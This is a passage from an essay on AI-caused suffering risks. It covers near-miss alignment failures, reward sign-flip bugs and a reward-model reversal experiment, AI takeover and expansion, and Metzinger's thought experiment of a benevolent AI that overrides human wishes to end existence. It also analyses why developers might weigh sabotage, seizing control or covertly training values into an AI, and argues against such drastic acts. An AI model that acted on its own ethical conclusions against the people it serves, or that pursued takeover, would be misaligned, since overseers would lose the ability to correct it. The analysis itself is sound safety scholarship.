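A superintelligence might also cause suffering because it needs workers. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour well, and an AI that builds robots or smaller programs to serve it might find pain the easiest way to steer them. Humans evolved empathy while living among others whose cooperation they needed, but an AI without rivals would have no such need. It might not even give its workers pleasure to balance the pain. According to one psychological theory, fear and disgust prompt specific responses, while joy encourages play and exploration that build a creature's skills and friendships over time. An AI that wanted obedient workers might therefore find fear useful but not joy. How likely this is depends on how simple a program can be and still suffer, which nobody knows.

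An AI might also run detailed simulations of people, to study them or to threaten someone who cares about them. Or it might try to create a utopia and get part of it wrong. Sotala and Gloor note that some Victorians opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from the historical record could give too much weight to a norm like that and too little to the pain. Present-day values may contain similar mistakes. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that aligning powerful AI with those values could make their blind spots about suffering permanent, so an AI can do what its makers want and still bring about an s-risk.

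### Extinction and alignment from a downside-focused view

People have downside-focused values if their values, combined with their beliefs about the world, imply that they should work on making bad outcomes less likely rather than good outcomes more likely. A total utilitarian who became convinced that the future would be dreadful would therefore have downside-focused values, but someone who gives suffering twice the weight of happiness and expects a thousand times as much happiness as suffering would not.

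For someone focused on reducing suffering, preventing human extinction is unlikely to be a priority, and considered purely as a way to reduce suffering, it might even do some harm. If a pandemic killed everyone, nobody from Earth would settle space, and nearly all the s-risks that humans might cause would disappear. Humanity would also lose any chance to relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, but the universe looks empty, so that loss is probably smaller than the reduction in s-risks.

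This conclusion is shaky because a pandemic or a nuclear war could well leave survivors whose descendants could rebuild. The catastrophe would then only delay the settlement of space, and a delay of some thousands of years hardly matters on a timescale of billions. The rebuilt civilisation could turn out wiser than today's, but if it had worse values, as Althaus and Gloor feared in the case of disaster shelters, the catastrophe would have raised the risk of astronomical suffering.

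Extinction caused by AI differs from other kinds of extinction because the AI would remain. It would probably spread into space, since more energy and raw material help with almost any goal. This gives downside-focused people a strong reason of their own to prevent an AI takeover. An AI that cared about suffering might run fewer simulations, or use robots that are slightly less efficient but don't feel pain. Alignment, the attempt to give AI the goals its makers intend, therefore looks good even to someone who gives happiness little weight. Sotala and Gloor recommend it, together with measures against arms races, which give developers an incentive to cut corners on safety.

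Concern about s-risk adds a precaution for when alignment fails. Developers could give an AI a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goal does not pass certain safety checks. Getting all of human values right is hard, but a goal that only avoids creating a hell should be easier. The fallback matters to downside-focused people because some alignment failures could be far worse than others.

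### Near misses

A near miss, in which alignment almost succeeds, could be worse than a complete failure. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik illustrates this with a mistake from the 2016 American election. An aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, asked the campaign's IT staff about an email that appeared to come from Google. The man who replied called the email "legitimate" when, by his own account, he had meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. If he had failed completely and typed gibberish, his reply would have done no harm.

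A paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, has a goal unrelated to minds, happy or unhappy. An AI with values close to human ones might fill the universe with creatures much like the ones people care about, and then treat them badly. Tomasik describes two versions. In SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect description V of everything humans value, but an error reverses the sign of its goal, so it maximises −V. It would then try to bring about whatever humans consider worst. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but the AI gets happiness slightly wrong and the creatures end up with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Their suffering would be much less intense than in SignFlip, because it would be a by-product rather than the AI's aim.

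He therefore suggests that the risk of a near miss follows a curve like the one economists draw for tax rates and revenue. The risk is about zero with no alignment research, because nobody is trying to give an AI human values, and zero again with perfect research. It peaks somewhere in between, so more research raises the risk if humanity is still short of the peak and lowers it if humanity is past it.

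Spreading concern for suffering could backfire in the same way. Persuading people that insects matter makes it more likely that a reversed AI would torment them. MisconfiguredMinds has a milder version of the problem. Since a human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a cow's about 3 billion, Tomasik estimates very roughly that an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Anyone who thinks a cow matters more than a twenty-eighth as much as a person would therefore consider a failed utopia full of cows worse than one full of people.

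But the curve covers only near misses, and Tomasik doesn't claim that they make up most of the total risk. An AI that had absorbed most of human morality might avoid causing the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate a torture victim if that helped it make paperclips. A slightly wrong idea of sentience might also lead an AI to create fewer minds that can suffer. He suspects that SignFlip and similar errors could be bad enough to make near misses the larger risk even if such errors are very unlikely, but says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

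*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that developers should stay well away from any AI design that could produce a "hyperexistential" outcome through a simple error, meaning an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. A single error could make an AI built to maximize V maximize −V instead. Such an AI would also be open to blackmail, because anyone threatening it would know exactly which outcome it ranked worst.

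To guard against an error that reverses an AI's goal, so that it seeks what it was meant to avoid, Yudkowsky proposes never giving an early AI a full account of human values, especially of fates worse than death. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators had not approved. If people label its training examples, they can mark death and everything worse than death with the same word, "bad". An error could still make the AI kill people, but it would have no description of worse fates to aim for. Yudkowsky prefers this to adding a decoy to the AI's goal, such as a clause that ranks a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it as the worst thing in the universe. If the goal were reversed, the AI would then fill the universe with harmless paper. He thinks the decoy would fail because a clever AI would see that only this clause put it at risk of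 that outcome, and would leave the clause out of its successors.

### How small is the target?

The usual reply to the near-miss argument, which Yudkowsky himself makes, is that an AI is unlikely to cause extreme suffering by accident. Most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to kill people as a side effect, whereas a fate worse than death requires an AI that aims for particular, very bad outcomes. In SignFlip, a single error leads to such an outcome only if the AI has a correct description of human values and can act on it across galaxies, and nobody notices the error in time.

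A small version of the error has already occurred. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a language model to write text that people rated highly. A mistake in the code reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced nonsense, but the mistake also reversed a penalty meant to keep the model close to natural language, so the model stayed fluent while being trained to get the worst possible ratings. The researchers called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The rating scale limited how bad the output could be. The raters had marked down sexually explicit text, so the model wrote sexually explicit text.

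In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of this bug, one participant lowered their estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000. Another answered a narrower question, giving a chance below one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed. This participant had made the same mistake many times, and the AI had failed to learn. They thought the bug more plausible in an AI that already knew a lot about the world before its makers gave it a goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. OpenAI's model partly fit that description because it had learned to write before the reward training began, but nobody had given it a formula for human values.

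A model's preferences can reverse without a sign error. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports an experiment on a reward model, a program that scores another model's answers during training. The researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject area, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. Its preferences also reversed in seven other areas, and more thoroughly than those of the underlying language model when trained on the same data. This suggests that a model's preferences can be linked closely enough to reverse together. The result makes reversal seem less far-fetched, but the researchers used harmful data on purpose and were looking for the effect, whereas a catastrophe would also require that nobody was checking for it.

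The narrow-target reply works well against SignFlip but much less well against MisconfiguredMinds, which needs only an ordinary mistake in a plan that creates enormous numbers of minds. The worst near misses are the least likely, and nobody knows how quickly probability rises as outcomes become milder.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a good future has a value of 1, extinction 0 and astronomical suffering −k. Without alignment work, the chance of a good future is 0% and the chance of astronomical suffering is 0.1%, and otherwise humanity dies out. Partial success at alignment raises the chance of a good future to 50% and the chance of astronomical suffering to 1%.

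Without the work, the expected value is −0.001k. With it, the expected value is 0.5 − 0.01k. The work is worth doing if the second figure is higher, which means that 0.5 must be greater than 0.009k, so k must be below about 56. Changing only the two s-risk figures gives very different limits:

| S-risk without the work | S-risk with the work | The work is worth doing if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | k is below about 56 |
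| 0.1% | 10% | k is below about 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% plus 1 in 30,000 | k is below 15,000 |
| 2% | 1% | k has any positive value |

A strict suffering minimiser gives no weight to the benefits of the good future. In the first three rows, the work raises the risk of suffering, so this person rejects it however small k is. In the last row, the work halves the s-risk, so even a strict minimiser may favour it. The good future will also contain some suffering, but the work still reduces the expected total if the good future contains less than 2% as much suffering as the bad one.

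The number k combines a moral judgement with a factual one. Suppose the bad future would contain a tenth as much suffering as the good future would contain happiness, and someone gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness. Then k is 10. This person supports the work in the first row and opposes the work in the second, though their values are the same in both cases. A total utilitarian would set k at 0.1 for that bad future, but might set it enormously high for a future like SignFlip.

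All the figures are guesses, because there is no data on how often civilisations that build AI end up with extreme suffering. Even whether alignment work increases or reduces suffering is uncertain, since it depends on whether unaligned AI would create more suffering than slightly misaligned AI. A developer can be sure that alignment work does harm only if they are also sure that slightly misaligned AI would create more suffering.

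Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb avoids k altogether. It tells people to maximise the chance of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If astronomical suffering and extinction both count as catastrophes, maxipok favours the work in every row, because the work raises the chance of an OK outcome from zero to 50%, whether the other 50% is peaceful extinction or astronomical suffering. Sotala and Gloor don't reject the rule as Bostrom wrote it, but they warn that people who discuss existential risk tend to think of outcomes worth zero and forget those worth less than zero. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects the rule on broader grounds, arguing that many actions can change the long-term future without changing existential risk. Maxipok would make sense if likely futures fell into two groups, very good ones and the rest. The invented example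 has three groups, and the gap in value between the lower two may be the largest.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

If astronomical suffering is a trillion times as bad as a good future is good, an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of that suffering cancels out the value of an otherwise certain good future. Letting a tiny probability of a vast harm override everything else, including harms that are sure to happen, is called fanaticism. It results from multiplying probabilities by stakes without limiting how large the stakes can be.

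Tomasik gives an example that ought to worry suffering-focused people in particular. Suppose that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering can at best remove that millionth, but if its goal flipped sign, it could create all the rest. So if the chance of a flip is greater than one in a million, it would be better if no AI opposed suffering. The guesses from the online discussion, 1 in 30,000 and less than one in a million, fall on either side of that threshold. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't endorse the result. He thinks that concern for suffering among people probably does good, partly because some of them will study problems like this one, but he is less sure that anyone should build that concern into an AI.

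*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* includes a debate about whether such odds should affect decisions. One participant compared acting on them to giving in to a stranger who claims to be God and threatens to torture an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over five dollars. If asked how likely the threat was to be real, this participant would say about one in a million, because it is hard to be more certain than that about anything, but still wouldn't pay. Another objected that paying the stranger rewards threats, whereas a bug doesn't threaten anyone. A third said their own one-in-a-million estimate was of a different kind because it was based on an error that a leading AI company had already made once.

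That last distinction supports careful checking for reversed signs, which takes a few hours and so is worthwhile even if an error is very unlikely. Drastic acts, however, do serious harm straight away, and the only argument for them may be a guess multiplied by a huge number. The same reasoning can also support the opposite act. There is some tiny chance that vast numbers of beings are suffering in distant galaxies and that only humanity's descendants could ever help them, so a fanatic would have to protect humanity above all else.

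Lexical views make this worse, because if the threshold applies to risks as well as outcomes, any increase in the chance of a life below it is decisive, however small. The "maximin" rule, under which people should choose the action with the best worst outcome, ignores probabilities altogether. Bostrom rejected it because extinction is possible whatever anyone does, so he took the rule to imply that everyone should enjoy the present as if there were no future. Sotala and Gloor answer that extinction isn't the worst outcome, so the rule would instead require people to avoid the worst suffering. They allow that there may be other reasons to reject the rule, and its disregard for probability is a good one.

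The known ways to stop tiny probabilities from dominating the decision have problems. One could ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. But if ten thousand projects each ran a risk of one in two million, each could ignore its own risk even though the combined risk was about 1 in 200. One could instead limit how bad any outcome can count as being. If no outcome can count as more than 1,000 times as bad as a good future is good, a one-in-a-million risk can cancel at most a thousandth of a good future's value. But then, past a certain point, further suffering hardly matters, which is close to the opposite of what suffering-focused people believe.

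### A benevolent AI that concludes humans should not exist

Near misses happen because an AI gets human values slightly wrong. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger asks what might happen if an AI got them right. He has long argued that nobody should risk creating artificial consciousness, because it might greatly increase the amount of suffering in the universe.

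His imaginary superintelligence is benevolent and respects the values that people gave it. It knows more about human minds than humans do, and everyone accepts it as an authority on ethics. It then reasons roughly as follows:

1. People value happiness, but living creatures hardly ever achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experience. Evolution has hidden this from them.
2. Suffering isn't simply happiness with a minus sign. It has an urgency that happiness lacks, which is why people feel that helping someone in pain matters more than cheering up someone who is already content.
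3. So minimising suffering is a higher human value than maximising happiness, although people haven't noticed that they hold it.
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. So it would be best for all future conscious beings on Earth if they never came into existence.

People would not accept this, because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, a drive to go on living almost no matter what. The AI "decides to act benevolently", but he doesn't say exactly what it does. He named the scenario after anti-natalists, who, like Benatar, generally don't favour killing anybody. He speaks of humanity ending its existence peacefully, but also expects people to go to war with such an AI at once.

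He stresses that none of this is a prediction and does not estimate how likely it is. He says the premise about the balance of experience "might be false", or that people might make it false. In his Scenario 2, the AI helps people change their brains so that life becomes worth living, though wild animals would still suffer.

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor objects that the thought experiment leaves out the hardest part, which is deciding what it means for people to really value something. An AI's makers have to decide this before the AI can work out what people value. If it infers people's values from what they do, it will count their attachment to life as one of their values, never as an existence bias. If it works out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, the answer depends on which of the many ways to resolve their inconsistencies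 its makers chose. If an AI ended up rejecting human existence and couldn't persuade people that it was right, its conclusion might only reflect its makers' choices.

The objection is strongest against step 3. People feel that relieving pain is more urgent than adding pleasure, but they also want to live, raise children and finish what they have started. Gloor, who himself gives suffering great weight, thinks that leaving out such goals misses something very important. The AI treats the feeling about pain as an insight and these desires as a bias, which needs a justification that more data about brains won't provide.

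He instead recommends a future that as many people as possible can support, that contains comparatively little suffering, and that doesn't turn into a disaster if something goes slightly wrong. He thinks the first condition probably rules out universal anti-natalism. Scenario 2 could meet that condition. He adds that suffering-focused people would be very uncooperative if they objected to a utopia because its inhabitants sometimes got sore muscles from climbing.

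### Five conclusions a developer might reach

An AI developer could combine these arguments into a case for extreme action. Five such cases follow, which developers may or may not accept. Each could fail in practice even if all its premises were true, for instance because other people would respond.

A developer might stop caring whether AI causes human extinction. This assumes that the future would contain more suffering than its happiness could make up for, that extinction would prevent this suffering, and that people now alive have no moral claim that would make extinction unacceptable. Many readers will reject the last assumption. But even those who accept it should doubt that extinction would prevent the suffering, because the AI that caused it could create more suffering than humanity would have.

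The case for obstructing alignment work is that it would reduce suffering overall. This assumes that a near miss, meaning an almost-aligned AI, would cause more suffering than a completely unaligned one, and that further research makes near misses more likely. The first assumption is weaker. It compares two kinds of AI that nobody has built, and Tomasik, who did more than most to explain the danger of near misses, says it isn't obvious which would be worse. He also suggests studying how to avoid near misses in particular, which is a better option than doing more or less alignment research.

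Present suffering justifies hurrying to build superintelligence only if haste adds very little risk. People and animals are suffering now in enormous numbers, and a well-aligned superintelligence could stop much of it, so each year of delay means another year of misery. But suppose, for illustration, that an s-risk would mean a billion times as much suffering as ten more years of the present world. Then arriving ten years early reduces expected suffering only if the hurry raises the chance of an s-risk by less than one in a billion, and nobody could know that the increase was that small. An AI that prioritized speed might also be dangerous. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses the equivalent of 10^14 potential lives. Sotala and Gloor point out that a superintelligence that took such a figure literally might use workers that suffer, because designing ones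 that don't would take time.

A more ambitious developer might want to take control of advanced AI and impose anti-suffering values on the future. This developer must believe that whoever would otherwise be in charge would allow astronomical suffering, that a single controller could prevent it, and that the developer's own understanding of suffering is good enough to make permanent. The last belief is the most doubtful, because suffering-focused thinkers disagree about whether happiness counts, where a threshold should lie, and whether frustrated preferences are bad in themselves. Gloor's objection to Metzinger is stronger here, because the developer would settle all these questions alone and then remove everyone else's power to correct the answers. A mistake about which programs can suffer could cause the kind of harm the developer meant to prevent.

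Finally, a developer might covertly train the same values into an AI without taking control of anything. The developer might reason that the AI will have great influence, that colleagues would refuse if asked, and that an AI that cares above all about suffering will reduce it. The last claim is the weakest. Sotala and Gloor warn that if several powerful AIs exist, the others would have a reason to create large amounts of suffering, or threaten to, in order to control the one that cares most about preventing it. Their warning is about a fallback goal that developers have adopted openly. Keeping the goal secret would also make it harder to catch a reversed sign, an error that would make the AI increase suffering instead of reducing it. People usually catch this kind of error because they know what the system is supposed to do and can see it doing the opposite, but the developer's colleagues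 wouldn't know to check for it.

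## Whether drastic action would reduce suffering

A developer who accepted one of those five cases for extreme action might still fail in the attempt, and a failed attempt could leave more suffering in the world than no attempt. Setting aside for now whether such an act would wrong anyone, one can judge it by its own goal by comparing the suffering expected with and without it.

### The cost of failure

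Let S be the amount of suffering to expect if nobody acts. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and that success removes all of S, while failure raises it by a fraction f, to (1 + f)S. With the attempt, expected suffering is (1 − p)(1 + f)S. This is less than S only if

f < p/(1 − p).

If p is 1%, the limit on f is 0.01/0.99, or just over 1%. An action with a 1% chance of preventing all future suffering therefore makes things worse on average if failure would increase that suffering by 2%.

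Success might also remove only part of the suffering. If it removes a fraction r, the limit on f becomes pr/(1 − p).

| Chance of success | Suffering removed by success | Failure must add less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | all | 100% |
| 10% | all | 11% |
| 1% | all | 1% |
| 1% | half | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% |

The last row could describe sabotage that delays one company's project. This is much easier than ending the world, but other companies would continue and most of the danger would remain. The limit is therefore as tight as it is for the plan in the third row, which is unlikely to succeed.

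Even human extinction might remove much less than all of S. An AI that killed everyone could cause suffering itself, and if no AI survived, aliens might later settle the space humans left empty. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) gives a simple model of the second possibility. In the model, aliens who settled this region of the universe would cause 1 unit of suffering. Humans who kept their values would cause half a unit, because they are probably more compassionate than the average civilisation. But there is a 50% chance that a rogue AI or ruthless competition takes over the expansion from Earth, which would then also cause 1 unit. Settlement from Earth therefore causes 0.75 units on average.

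Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that aliens would come if humans did not. Extinction then reduces expected suffering by only a third, from 0.75 units to 0.5. An attempt with a 1% chance of success would reduce expected suffering overall only if failure increased it by less than about 0.34%. If the chance of aliens coming is above 75%, even successful extinction increases expected suffering, though Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident.

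f is an average over everything that could follow a failure, and most failed attempts would probably have no effect on the distant future. But even if nine in ten had no lasting effect, the remaining tenth would still have to add less than about 10% on average when p is 1%.

An attempt with a one-in-a-million chance of success helps only if failure worsens humanity's long-term prospects by less than about one part in a million, and nobody can forecast the far future of a damaged civilisation that precisely. There is a case for thinking f is tiny. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, described a view it associated with some people concerned about the very long-term future, that humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe short of extinction and its long-term prospects would be relatively unchanged. But "relatively unchanged" is too imprecise to show that f is below one in a million.

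There are also reasons to expect a lasting change for the worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* argues that disasters which make war more likely could speed up the race between nations to build advanced AI and leave less room for compromise. Even pure negative utilitarians might therefore want to prevent such disasters, though the essay calls the question "quite unsettled". A faster race would make it more tempting to cut corners on safety. DiGiovanni points out that unstable democracies may also give malevolent leaders more chances to take power. The survivors might also have worse values, as Althaus and Gloor feared.

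S-risk researchers call conditions like these risk factors. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* defines them as factors that make s-risks more likely or more severe without being s-risks themselves, much as bad government worsens the damage from an earthquake without causing it. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* adds that they probably compound, so the worst cases arise when several occur together. For example, if s-risk were proportional to the product of the chance of great-power war, the intensity of the AI race and the chance of a sadistic dictator, a failed attack that raised each by 10% would raise s-risk by about a third.

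A disaster can also have the opposite effect. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their capitals, and a frightening attack might push governments to cooperate on AI. So f could be negative in some cases. But a person planning an attack has to believe that its average effect, over all the ways it could go wrong, is below a limit of 1% or less. The known risk factors mostly suggest it isn't.

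### When anyone can act alone

The person planning the act would have to estimate p, r and f, and different people would estimate them differently. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies what happens when several people can each take the same action alone and all of them want only what is best for everyone.

In their model, an action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N people sees V plus a random error and acts if the result looks positive. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, so nobody is biased. Suppose V is negative and each person has a probability q of misjudging it as positive. The chance that all N get it right is (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one person acts is

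1 − (1 − q)^N.

If ten people could each carry out a harmful act, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it as beneficial, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Someone therefore acts about 40% of the time. With fifty people, the chance that someone acts rises to 92%. Whether the act happens depends only on the most optimistic person's estimate, however sound the others' judgements are. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the prize's value.

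One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Many other people could have released rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also covers sabotage. If a project needs everyone's cooperation, any one member can spoil it, and the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr can return from the dead only if everything in the world weeps for him, and he stays dead because one giantess refuses. If hundreds of people in a laboratory have access to a good project, its safety depends on the judgement of the person who thinks worst of it.

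The 40% figure assumes independent errors. People who read the same essays and talk to the same friends tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were perfectly correlated, the chance that someone acts would fall back to 5%. But shared errors also make agreement misleading, because a person who finds that nine friends agree may feel that ten people have checked the argument when in effect only one has.

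Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation make themselves less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the effect. The simplest way is to share information and discuss the decision. If that isn't possible, or doesn't settle the disagreement, each person should correct their own estimate before acting, by asking what the action is probably worth given that everyone else considered it and declined. In one version of the model, where the actions people face are as likely to be good as bad and errors are of typical size 1, two people should each act only if the estimated value is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold is 1. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, and strong feelings about the answer make it even harder.

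The remaining remedy is for people to defer to the group, even when they believe the majority is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Deferring can mean obeying existing laws, holding a vote, or, when no vote is possible, acting only if a majority would probably approve. Letting the tallest person decide would also remove the curse, since one person is no more likely to err towards action than inaction, but a vote is better because outliers don't decide it. If the ten people in the example voted, the group would go ahead only if at least six made the same mistake. With independent errors, the chance of that is about three in a million.

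Bostrom and colleagues also mention a moral argument for giving a vote to everyone the action would affect, not only those able to carry it out. For an act that would kill everyone or give one group permanent control of the future, that means all of humanity, and a developer can be fairly sure that most people would vote against it.

A well-known objection to Bostrom and colleagues' principle is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is far from clear that, historically, their principle would have done more good than harm. They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent thinking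 that the unilateralist's curse partly made up for it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes their admission central to its case against the principle.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse affects people who take their own estimates at face value, not every group whose members can act alone. This is true, and the model allows for it, but it doesn't help someone who is about to take drastic action based on a private calculation.

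Ellsberg's case also differs from extreme action in a way the model leaves out. By publishing the papers, Ellsberg gave millions of people the means to judge the war for themselves, and they could have decided that the leak changed nothing. An employee who makes a laboratory's dangers public does the same, but someone who secretly sabotages the laboratory decides the matter for everyone else.

### Backlash

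People who want to reduce s-risks depend on the goodwill of others. They need AI companies to hire them, journals to publish them and officials to listen to them. Tomasik feared that suffering reducers could become "a despised group", and pointed to cases in which violence had damaged a whole field of ideas. Opponents of technology are sometimes associated with the Unabomber, and animal advocates with the violent tactics of a few. Tomasik also thought that Nazi atrocities had made eugenics more taboo than it would otherwise have been. Eugenics is an imperfect example, because it already had much wrong with it, but it does show how firmly people can link an idea with its worst adherents.

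The same could happen to concern about suffering. Nearly everyone already wants less of it, and Tomasik feared that an aggressive movement would exhaust this sympathy and make people suspicious of anyone who spoke up for powerless creatures. So few people work on s-risks that a single attacker could easily become the best-known person connected with the subject. Similarly, many people first heard of efilism when a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in 2025.

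Backlash does harm even if the act succeeds, unless the act leaves nobody alive. A saboteur might delay a project by six months but cause every laboratory to stop hiring people who talk about s-risk. Research on how to keep AI systems from threatening one another, or from being trained on a reversed goal, would then be done by people who care less about the worst outcomes, or not be done at all. This lowers r as well as raising f in the failure calculation.

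Secrecy isn't much of a solution. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Tomasik considers whether people may work against others' values in private if nobody finds out. He advises against it, because one slip could ruin a reputation and deceivers often give themselves away without noticing. He admits that his advice takes "a little bit of faith", since some deceptions stay hidden. A developer would also have to keep the secret for years from investigators, colleagues and possibly AI systems examining the evidence.

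### Tomasik's case for compromise

Tomasik supports cooperation even though he is pessimistic about the future. He estimated a chance of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents, not counting happiness. He still thought that people trying to reduce suffering should let others pursue space settlement and ask for stronger safeguards against suffering in return.

His main reason is practical. Someone will keep developing the technology, and stopping everyone would take extreme measures. Those who continue will be the people who most want to build AI and settle space, and they will end up with most of the power. Fighting them gives suffering reducers a tiny chance of getting everything they want, while a deal gives them a much better chance of getting a good part of it. With invented numbers, a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering prevents 1% of it on average,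 but a 50% chance of preventing a tenth of it prevents 5%. A deal also helps in the other 30% of cases, in which space settlement prevents more suffering than it causes.

Cooperation is possible because the two sides want different things. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people usually doesn't also want wild animals starving on every planet or worker programs that feel pain. The settlers might give up little by leaving those out, and doing so might spare nearly all the victims. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that rivals for power can both expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one side wins everything. He suggests preparing for such deals by supporting democracy, trade, moral tolerance and global governance.

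In *Reasons to Be Nice*, he explains why groups often fail to cooperate even when both would gain, using two clubs that each promote a text editor, Emacs or Vi. Both have a booth at the same fair. A club can spend its time on its own booth, which wins it 15 extra sign-ups, or on publicity for the whole fair, which brings 10 to each club. Each club thinks the other's editor is harmful and subtracts half a point for every sign-up the other gets. The scores come out like this, with the Emacs club's first:

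| | Vi club helps the fair | Vi club works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs club helps the fair** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs club works on its booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Each club scores 10 points more by working on its own booth, whatever the other does, so both do that and get 7.5. If both had helped the fair instead, each would have got 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the worse result would be hard to avoid if the clubs never met again. But the fair is held every year, and a club that behaves selfishly one year can expect the same in return the next. Tomasik cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which the most successful strategies were never the first to stop cooperating. He suggests that donors with opposed views on space settlement could cooperate in a similar way, by giving the money they would otherwise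 spend on campaigns against each other to a project that both sides support.

The comparison with a repeated game has limits. Tomasik says that people should stop helping a group that keeps taking advantage of them, and a group that never gets anything in return might conclude that it has no reason to cooperate. But withdrawing help from a rival is much less extreme than attacking one. A repeated game also assumes that there will be another round. A developer who believes that the first powerful AI will decide everything that follows may expect no later round, which makes future retaliation a much weaker reason for restraint.

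### What others gain by taking s-risk seriously

In an online discussion of Daniel's 2017 talk, one participant argued that an s-risk could be more than a million times as bad as extinction without being a million times less likely, so everybody should focus on s-risks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, didn't accept the figure of a million. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps ten times less effective. On these guesses, s-risks should come first only for someone who thinks they are at least 1,000 times as bad as extinction.

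Christiano nevertheless thought that people with more ordinary values should put some resources into understanding s-risks. He considered thinking about the problem and looking for new ways to reduce it much more promising than any specific measure then known. He also argued that if nobody else studies s-risks, people who fear them have a strong incentive to spread suffering-focused ethics so that more people will. Christiano regarded the spread of those views as bad for people who don't hold them, who could weaken that incentive by doing some of the research themselves.

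He proposed a compromise in which everyone would spend a little time on s-risks and take the easiest opportunities to reduce them, while suffering-focused altruists would do fewer things that make the destruction of the world more likely. Sotala said he supported this and agreed not to destroy the world, adding a smiley. Another participant had a gut feeling that they would be less likely to blow up the planet, given the chance, if more intelligent people took s-risk seriously, but wasn't sure they endorsed the feeling.

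Taken literally, that last remark is a bad reason to fund s-risk research. Paying people because they might otherwise do something terrible rewards threats and would teach others to make them. Christiano seems to have seen this danger, since he advised people who aren't focused on s-risk to bargain as if the suffering-focused people would never use extortion. His other reasons, which don't involve threats, are that the research is cheap and neglected and helps prevent outcomes that nearly everybody dreads. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* compares the future to a lottery in which some tickets lead to astronomical suffering. Preventing extinction buys more tickets, while reducing s-risks raises the value of every ticket, whether or not one wanted more of them.

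### Acting without knowing the long-run effects

Even a well-run attempt that provoked no backlash would have effects that nobody can foresee. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. DiGiovanni says it affects s-risk work of any kind, since unpredictable events can stop a good influence from growing or turn it into a bad one. He suggests looking for lasting conditions that the world could soon enter, such as control by an AI with fixed goals, and steering away from those that make s-risks more likely. He also suggests leaving future people better able to prevent s-risks, since they will know more about them.

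Drastic action is poorly suited to steering the world toward a better lasting condition or to leaving decisions to future people. To steer the world by sabotage, a developer has to know which lasting condition would follow. If a developer cripples the most advanced laboratory and a less careful one finishes first, the world may end up in the condition the developer was trying to avoid. Extinction would leave no future people, and a seizure of power would prevent future people from making their own decisions. DiGiovanni is unsure that even ordinary alignment research reduces s-risks on balance, because it could produce near misses or give malevolent people control of powerful AI. If the effects of such a well-studied activity are this hard to predict, someone confident about the effects of an attack has probably overlooked something.

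One might answer that inaction has unforeseeable effects too. If the unknown effects of each option are as likely to be good as bad, they cancel out, and the choice depends on the foreseeable effects, which for an attack include deaths, injuries and grief. If the unknown effects don't cancel out, nobody can tell which option they make worse, so the claim that the attack would reduce suffering has no support.

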